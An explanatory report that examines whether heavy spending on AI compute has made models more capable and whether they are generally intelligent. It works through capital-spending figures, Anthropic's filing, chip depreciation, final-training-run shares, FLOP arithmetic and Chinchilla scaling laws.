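# Spending on AI computing power: has it made AI more capable, and are today's systems generally intelligent?

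## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as translating a document or writing a computer program. The best-known AI systems today are large language models, which produce text and code one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on them. Making and running these models takes a lot of *compute*, the amount of calculation a computer performs, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Companies get compute by buying chips and building data centres to hold them. Landymore reported in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that the bank Morgan Stanley expects spending on AI data centres to reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. Meta says it will spend $600 billion on infrastructure in the United States.

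People disagree about what this money has bought, and two claims come up often. One is that heavy investment has made AI meaningfully more capable, so that systems now do useful things they could not do a few years ago. The other is that today's systems, whatever they cost, are still primitive and not generally intelligent. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ in ways that matter. *Narrow AI* performs well only on the kind of task it was built or trained for.

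The two claims answer different questions, and both could be true.

### How a current system is made and used

The work starts with **pretraining**. Engineers take an enormous collection of text and code and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters). Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text is "the recipe calls for two cups of" and the next word is "flour". If the model gave "flour" a probability of 0.5, its penalty is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it gave 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.11. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average penalty on text the model has never seen is its *log-perplexity*, and lower is better. Researchers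 have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how far log-perplexity falls as the model, the data and the compute grow.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents and not much else. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using examples of requests with good responses. The next stage is **reasoning training**, in which the model attempts a problem many times, writing out intermediate steps, and a program checks each final answer. The training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers don't have to write out solutions, but they need a reliable way to check answers, which is why the method suits mathematics and programming so well.

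Running the finished model is called **inference**. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, and each token of output uses some compute, so a model that writes out a long chain of working costs more to run than one that answers at once. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 cost about $30 per puzzle on one reasoning test in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

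A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a **harness**, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. For example, the model might write a request to run some code. The harness runs the code and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues, perhaps for hours. The **application** is the product built on top of the harness that a customer sees, such as a chat window or a coding assistant.

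Companies spend money at each of these stages. Pretraining, reasoning training and inference all require chips and electricity, and training also requires data, researchers' salaries and many failed experiments. With the harness and the application, more of the money goes to programmers, sales staff and fitting the product into customers' businesses. Capital spending (*capex*), what a company pays for long-lived assets like data centres and chips, covers several stages at once, because the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. An average AI data centre takes roughly two years to build, according to David Cahn's *AI in 2026*, so money a company commits to a new site this year cannot have improved the model it sells this year.

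### Three things "primitive" can mean

In the argument over AI, people use "primitive" in at least three senses and often slide from one to another.

Sometimes "primitive" means *early*. The aeroplanes of 1910 were primitive in this sense because they flew and better ones followed. Calling AI primitive in this sense is a forecast that better systems will follow, and the relevant evidence is the trend from one generation of systems to the next. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talked this way at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026).

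It can also mean *confined*, able to do only what its training covered. A trend won't help much in judging this, but giving the system a task it has not met will. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet released a test for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI). The system sees a few grids of coloured squares that follow an unstated rule and must produce the grid that completes the pattern. Not everyone accepts that such puzzles capture anything general. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that the test is "so specific and weird".

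The harshest sense is *pattern matching*, in which the system bases its answer on resemblance to training examples, without a method that would work for new cases. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve and one who knows long multiplication will give the same answers up to 12 times 12, but only the second can work out 13 times 17. People often describe this failing as a lack of "understanding", which is hard to check, but changing the question can test whether the system has a working method.

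Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta to found his own company, makes a version of this criticism. He argued at Davos that current systems cannot plan as people do because they have no "world model" with which to predict the consequences of an action. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a related argument in its chapter on robotics. According to the chapter, a system that only watches or reads typically learns which things occur together, while a system that acts in the world can test and revise its ideas about cause and effect. AAAI (2025) adds that having a body is not strictly necessary for this, so the argument does not rule out language models learning cause and effect.

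A system can be primitive in one of these senses but not another. A pocket calculator does only arithmetic, but it uses a correct method. A language model could handle an enormous range of tasks while using unreliable methods for some of them. Nobody can therefore check the claim that "AI is still primitive" until the speaker says which sense they mean.

### Many tasks and general intelligence

A chess engine searches millions of possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions. The best engines have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, but they cannot play draughts, even on the same board, until a programmer rewrites them.

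A general-purpose language model can translate Portuguese, find a fault in a program and draft a lease with one set of parameters, because its pretraining text contained all of these kinds of writing. A general intelligence would have to do more. It would have to learn like a capable new employee, who picks up a firm's unusual filing system from two examples on Monday, still knows it on Friday, and notices without being told when the system can't handle a document.

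Doing well on a long list of tasks isn't enough to show general intelligence. If a model does well on a thousand tasks, it may have abilities that would carry over to a new one, or its training may have happened to cover those thousand kinds of task, and it will fail on the next. The good scores are consistent with both explanations. Models have also been uneven in ways that would be strange in a person. Science News noted that in early 2025 they could answer doctoral-level science questions and still miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Later models may well get that right, but correcting a known error reveals little about the errors nobody has found yet.

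At Davos, Hassabis said that today's systems are missing the ability to learn from a few examples, continuous learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. The AAAI panel had listed similar weak points the year before, including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for past episodes, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Part of this follows from how the systems work. If a model's parameters stay fixed during inference, whatever it picks up during a job is kept only in the text it is working with or in notes that the harness has saved. That can help a lot, but it's not obviously the same as an employee getting better at her work over a year.

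Breadth still matters in judging whether a system is general. A model with a thousand skills is much harder to dismiss as narrow than a chess engine is, and people's abilities are uneven too. If the model's skills ever covered most paid work, many people would stop caring about the tasks it couldn't do. OpenAI's definition of AGI, AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, also emphasizes breadth. Its leaders openly invoked AGI's arrival in September 2026, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

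### Four possible combinations

Since capability can rise with or without generality, there are four cases to keep apart.

A system can become more capable without becoming general. Each generation of chess engines played better than the last but still could do nothing except play chess. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more useful example.

The leading companies say they are trying to build a system that is both more capable and general. There is no example that everyone accepts, but such a system would outperform its predecessor and could also take on an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does.

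Spending on computing power can also leave a model no more capable and no more general than before. For example, a company might double its data centres to serve the same chatbot to twice as many customers.

The odd case is a system that is generally intelligent but that more spending has not made more capable. Humans are the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and spending more on their offices doesn't make them more intelligent. Similarly, a company that had already built AGI could spend another hundred billion dollars on a successor that performed no better.

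Evidence on one question therefore often doesn't answer the other. A higher test score suggests a more capable model but may have no bearing on generality. An absurd mistake counts against generality but doesn't show whether last year's model made more such mistakes.

### Why people argue about them together

The scale of the spending links the two claims. In October 2025 David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the sums that companies were planning to invest over the next ten years. He compared talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new data centres with annualised revenue of about $12 billion for ChatGPT and a little over $5 billion for Anthropic. He also thought that markets and scientists were diverging, because spending implied a rising probability of AGI while several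 leading researchers were pushing their forecasts back.

If Cahn is right, any reason to doubt AGI is also a reason to doubt the investment, and companies that need investors have a motive to say that AGI is near. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt making this point about the companies, saying that they have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

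Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, sees "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He said this could cause a financial crash, because the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. He went on to call a stall "an unlikely scenario" and said he expects progress to continue, as Landymore also reported, though quotations of Bengio often leave this out.

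The technology analyst Benedict Evans rejects the link altogether. He says you don't have to believe in AGI to believe that generative AI will change advertising, search and software, and that the oil and gas industry spends some $600 billion every year without anyone finding it absurd. A reader who commented under Cahn's post calculated that a one-off productivity gain of 3%, with world output at about $110 trillion a year, would be worth around $3.3 trillion annually without AGI. The reader more or less admitted that the 3% is a guess. A larger difficulty is that the gain might go to the users of AI and not to the firms that paid for the data centres. Airlines are the standard example of a useful industry that earns little, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, fears the same for the biggest data-centre operators, according to Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end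 up resembling airlines*. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, also doubts the returns. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, that an investment of $3 trillion needs a substantial return and "we're nowhere close to generating that".

Part of Cahn's case is out of date. He wrote that progress in new models had tapered off, but a year later Axios described major gains from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. His own firm, Sequoia Capital, has since published *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. He also compared spending with revenue, and better models do not answer that argument unless customers pay for them. Investors seem unsure: Mathis's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, from late October 2026, described a Wall Street that still expects AI to transform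 the economy while investors pull back funding. Even a crash would be limited evidence about AI's capabilities, since slower progress than investors had counted on would be enough to cause one, and existing models would still work as well as before.

### Where opinion stands

LeCun holds that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence and that the field needs a different approach. Hassabis says today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, but he sees a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade with systems not built exactly like today's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same Davos meeting that models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

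The survey usually cited for the views of researchers more broadly is in the AAAI report of March 2025, where 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The report's 24-member panel drew on answers from 475 researchers (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). But respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% took the questions on robotics, so the 76% should not be read as a share of all 475. The answers also predate every system of 2026, and the question was whether *scaling* would be enough, so respondents could doubt that and still expect AGI to arrive by some other route. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argues that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies, so a survey made up mostly of academics would lean sceptical and a survey of company staff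 would lean optimistic.

So counting how many people agree with either claim won't settle it. The discussion of capability starts with how much money is spent and how much of it goes into models at all. It then covers the gains from larger training runs and the further gains from reasoning training and tools. Higher scores then need checking against useful work, and any remaining gain has to be divided between computing power and better methods. The discussion of generality starts with a definition, because anyone who chose one after seeing the results could pick the definition that gave the answer they wanted. It then covers tests for pattern matching, followed by the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, which are probably the hardest evidence to explain for anyone who thinks these systems only repeat what they have seen.

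## How much of the spending reaches a model

Most headline figures for AI spending cover four American companies: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Together they spent over $210 billion on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's calculation in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, more than twice what it spent a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, according to Martin's *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (2026). Amazon and Meta therefore spent at least $113 billion together.

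The four companies forecast spending of $720–740 billion for the full year. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total mixes different periods, because Microsoft's $170 billion covers its financial year, which ends in June 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

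Plans for 2027 are vaguer. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that capital spending would "increase significantly in 2027" and promised details with the next results, as quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). The Taiwanese report puts Alphabet's 2027 spending above $300 billion, but the remarks it quotes from Ashkenazi don't include that figure. Bank of America's upper estimate for the biggest data-centre operators' combined spending in 2027 is $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), but the companies have not promised to spend that much.

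Only a small part of this money pays for training a model that anyone will use. That part is what remains after subtracting money that companies have promised but not spent, the cost of replacing old chips, computing unrelated to the leading AI laboratories, and computing that those laboratories use for other purposes.

### Money promised and money spent

Anthropic is a good example of the gap between promised and actual spending because it recently had to publish its accounts. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public, on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. In the amended version, the company disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

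Anthropic's $895.4 billion is spread over many years, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic is outspending the four companies behind the $720–740 billion above. Only $70 billion of it falls due in the next twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). A slightly later version of the filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which Anthropic expects to spend about half by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Financial Express reported that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which works out to a total of about $18.8 billion, roughly a fiftieth of what it has promised to spend.

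The commitments also vary in how binding they are. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main contracts with their exit terms. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. That deal has also grown quickly. In May, a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. By October, the monthly figure at full delivery was about $3.1 billion.

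Press totals for Anthropic's commitments differ partly because they count different things. Reuters reported at least $518 billion in September, based on an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion in October by adding firm commitments to possible spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Another figure, $750 billion, includes up to $150 billion for deals that Anthropic was still negotiating, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) cautions that it is not a debt on the company's books. The apparent growth of over 70% in five weeks, from $518 billion in September to $895 billion in November, is at least partly an effect of differences in counting.

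The same caution applies to Meta's $600 billion pledge for the United States. Meta expects to spend at most $145 billion this year, so the pledge has to cover several years.

### Replacing old chips

Some of the money that companies do spend only makes up for the declining value of what they already own. Economists call total spending on long-lived assets gross investment. Net investment is what remains after subtracting the value that existing assets lost during the year. The difference is modest for a railway, because track lasts for decades, but AI chips lose value much faster.

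Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates tried to measure the difference in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026). He starts from an estimate, current in April, that the four companies' gross spending in 2026 will be $650 billion. He calculates that net investment is only about $215 billion if the hardware earns most of its return in its first three years, and $125 billion if it has a two-year life.

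A rough calculation shows where the $215 billion comes from. It uses round spending figures of $250 billion for 2024, $400 billion for 2025 and $650 billion for 2026, and assumes that everything loses a third of its original value each year. The loss in 2026 is then a third of the $1,300 billion total, or about $433 billion. Subtracting that from the $650 billion spent that year leaves $217 billion.

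The result depends heavily on the assumed three-year life. The companies assume in their own accounts that servers last five or six years. Brightman assumes a shorter life because the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used since 2023, fell from a peak near $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025, and to below $1 on the open market in early 2026. But in May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year, as Anthropic and OpenAI hurried to secure capacity. If old chips can still earn good money, their economic life is longer. The calculation also seems to assume that buildings and power equipment wear out as fast as chips. At Microsoft, about 75% of capital spending now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, according to 聯合新聞網, so about a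 quarter goes on things that should last longer. Net investment is therefore probably higher than $215 billion, though Brightman finds that even with a seven-year life it would be less than 60% of the gross figure.

The net figure may matter most to an investor, but it's less useful for judging whether AI has become more capable, because a new chip does far more calculation than the one it replaces. Brightman gives the example of a data centre that already draws all the electricity it can get. If the owner swaps every chip for one that does twice the work per watt, the computing power doubles, even though much of the spending is counted as replacement. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. So replacement spending shouldn't be ignored when estimating how much compute there is.

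### Whose chips they are

Most running AI chips are probably not used by the companies whose models make the news. Epoch AI measures different kinds of chip by the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. It estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, the equivalent of about 16 million were running by then.

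| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main basis for the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo, and Amazon's data centres in Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its two large sites in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business |
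| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Very roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates from mid-2025 |

Epoch AI concludes that these five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, though it calls the estimates more tentative than its usual work. The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest, since neither company reports how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses. At Meta, those other uses include the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Elsewhere, chips run models from smaller developers, generate images and video, and support research in fields like biology and robotics. Some of this is valuable, but it won't improve the next version of ChatGPT or Claude.

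The laboratories' share has been growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's total and their compute keeps growing a third faster than that total. They would have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's, which would be a problem for forecasts that assume the recent pace continues.

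### The same dollar in several accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the same chips can appear in two companies' accounts. This overlap gets worse when the supplier is also an investor. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing in three parts, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026), and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Google also both invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

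Suppose Amazon pays $5 billion for chips, then invests $5 billion in Anthropic, which uses the money to rent those chips. People call this kind of arrangement a circular deal. Adding the three transactions gives $15 billion of AI spending, but there are only $5 billion worth of chips. Counting only what owners pay for chips, or only what laboratories pay to use them, avoids this error.

Compute can also be counted twice. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The table above lists those chips under xAI because it describes the end of 2025, but a newer table would have to move them to Anthropic.

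Chips bought through circular deals can still train a model, whoever paid for them. But these deals weaken the argument that rising cloud revenue proves there is demand from outside the industry.

### What a laboratory does with its share

A laboratory uses its compute to serve customers, run experiments and carry out the **final training runs** that produce its released models. Anthropic's filing gives the best recent figures for serving customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. That share was 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

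The last item could be large. Anthropic says that in September Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase, and running Claude for its own engineers uses compute without necessarily training anything. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it decides the split, so the two-thirds figure depends on accounting choices that outsiders can't check. The company also says customers wanted more compute than it had, so with more chips it might have used a larger share to serve them.

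The filing doesn't separate experiments from final runs, but Denain and Wu (2026) do in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed in Hong Kong, and they publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how much computation each model took and convert it into dollars. They then compared the cost of the final runs with each company's total spending on research and development compute, allowing three months between the spending and a model's release.

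Final training runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's share was about $500 million out of $5 billion in 2024. The rest paid for work such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that the company never released.

These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. OpenAI's figure is from 2024, before it had released most of the models now in use.

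Developers need the other 80% or 90%, because without the experiments they wouldn't know which final run was worth doing. But the first developer's spending is a poor guide to what the model itself costs to produce, because, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns what worked can skip many of the experiments and produce a similar model for much less money.

Together, these shares give a very rough estimate of how much computing goes into final runs. If the leading laboratories use half of the world's AI compute, devote two thirds of that to research and training, as Anthropic does, and use between 9.6% and 22.6% of that portion for final runs, then final runs take between 3% and 7.5% of the total. That amount is shared among all the models that five laboratories release. The exact numbers are unreliable because the estimate combines figures from different companies and years,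 some measured in dollars and others in chips, but only very different assumptions would bring the share close to half.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run can be calculated directly from the hardware. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, about two and a half times the speed that Denain and Wu assume for the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100.

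Chips never reach their top speed for long in practice, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The fraction they do achieve is called *utilisation*, and here it is 35%. So:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The imaginary run would use 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than 2,000 times the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020, and about 18 times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

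The total depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. For pretraining, Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35%, so the example is at the optimistic end. At 15%, the same chips running for the same 90 days would perform only 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning training is less efficient still, because much of it is inference, which keeps the chips less busy. At 10% utilisation, the total would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Two companies could therefore spend the same amount on the same chips, yet one's training run could be three or more times larger than the other's.

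Denain and Wu's method also converts FLOP into money, by dividing the total by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly price. On H800s at 35% utilisation, the 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP run would take about 546 million chip-hours. At their assumed price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, it would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion. If OpenAI's chips were similar, the same method in reverse implies that the roughly $500 million it spent on final runs in 2024 bought between 0.9 × 10^26 and 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

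Even the higher price of $1.6 billion is about 0.2% of what the four big companies plan to spend in a year. Using their capital spending to estimate the compute in a single model would therefore overstate it by a factor of several hundred.

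## What larger training runs have bought

Using more compute in pretraining lowers a model's log-perplexity, which researchers also call the *loss*. Since 2020, they have been able to estimate before a training run how far it will lower the loss, which helps explain why companies were willing to pay for such large runs.

### Scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and found that the loss fell smoothly as the models, the training text or the compute grew. Some of these trends held as scale increased more than ten-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%.

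A developer with more compute can build a larger model, train it on more text, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and text should grow in step, by about 3.2 times each. People usually call their result Chinchilla, after the model they built to test it. They also fitted a formula to their measurements:

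L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because writing is partly unpredictable. After "two cups of", the next word could be "flour" or "sugar".
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, where N is the number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, where D is the number of tokens.

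The remaining letters are constants that make the curve fit the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula, and then ten times both, gives:

| Model and training text | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss, with the floor of 1.69 |
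| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the larger run needs about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 100 times the 5.9 × 10^23 of the smaller one. The extra compute halves the part of the loss that training can reduce, from 0.25 to 0.12. The total loss falls by only 6% because the remaining 1.69 can't be removed by any amount of training. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve the reducible part again, to about 0.06.

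The formula also shows why the balance between model size and the amount of training text matters. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.99, worse than Chinchilla's 1.94, although the two runs used similar amounts of compute. That 0.05 difference went with a clear gap on a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored about 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

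The original constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the measurements from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly with those constants. Their own fit puts the floor at about 1.82. With their constants, the loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and the reducible part falls by a little more than half. The overall pattern survives, but the floor is much higher. The original prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the new floor, so under the new constants no model could reach it.

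### Why a small fall can bring a new ability

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Spending 100 times as much lowers the loss to 1.81 and raises that probability to about 16%, which at first seems too small a gain to justify the expense.

One reason is that the loss is averaged over all tokens, which hides large improvements on a few. Most tokens are easy to predict, and even a small model can guess the second half of a common phrase, but a few are very hard. In a long computer program, for example, one token in a thousand might depend on a rule that the programmer set out 400 lines earlier. A model that can't connect the two might give the right token a probability of 0.01, and a model that can might give it 0.5. Only the second model can follow the program, yet its average loss is lower by just ln(50)/1000, or about 0.004.

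Another reason is that useful jobs have many steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish a 20-step job without an error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. Steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only finished jobs. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument and shows that many apparent jumps turn into smooth curves when the scoring gives partial credit. However, a partly correct job is of little use to a customer who needs the whole job done.

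A scaling law can't predict which ability will come next, because its formula includes the numbers of parameters and tokens but no measure of particular skills such as programming, law or arithmetic. Two models could have the same average loss even if one had improved at code and the other at poetry. So even when a scaling law predicts the loss accurately, a company may not know what it will be able to sell.

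### The case for a wall

In autumn 2024, news reports began to claim that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth their cost. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, seemed to confirm this. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and many users found it hard to see what the extra money bought. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an autumn 2025 article, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

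GPT-5 followed that summer. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less than GPT-4.5, which would make it OpenAI's first new generation with a smaller pretraining run than its predecessor.

Another worry was that developers would run out of text. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model infinitely large, the size term in the formula would disappear but the text term would stay at 0.163, so the loss couldn't go below 1.85. The tenfold larger model with tenfold more text does better, at 1.81. More compute is therefore of limited use without more text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public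 text suitable for training, and expected developers to run out between 2026 and 2032.

The limit is less strict than it sounds. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. At least one large developer also had not run short of text by 2026. Microsoft built the reasoning model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on a base model that trained on 30 trillion tokens but used only about half of the company's unique web text, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, the blogger zrss's summary of the technical report. The unused half may not be any good, though, since developers try to use their best text first.

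The best-known version of the case comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, helped start the scaling era there and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He still thought large computers mattered, but he said scaling had become so dominant that companies had stopped looking for new ideas. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the results.

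### Too few chips and cheaper gains elsewhere

A more mundane possibility is that OpenAI held back from a much larger pretraining run because it didn't have enough chips for one and had better uses for the chips it had.

You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. That minimum looks low. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so at 35% utilisation, finishing the run in 90 days would take roughly 370,000 of them. OpenAI also had to serve its customers and run experiments on the same chips. Tying up half of its chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer. Many of the chips were also in different data centres, and training one model across several is less efficient.

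The old pace was never going to last. Multiplying the compute used to train a model by 100 every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. Even if the same increase took three years, capacity would have to grow almost fivefold a year.

Meanwhile, companies had found that reasoning training could improve a base model at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining a larger one. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead", but that reasoning offered higher returns for now, which he expected to fall to the level of pretraining's. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025, and the way to do that was to train a reasoning model on a modestly sized base model.

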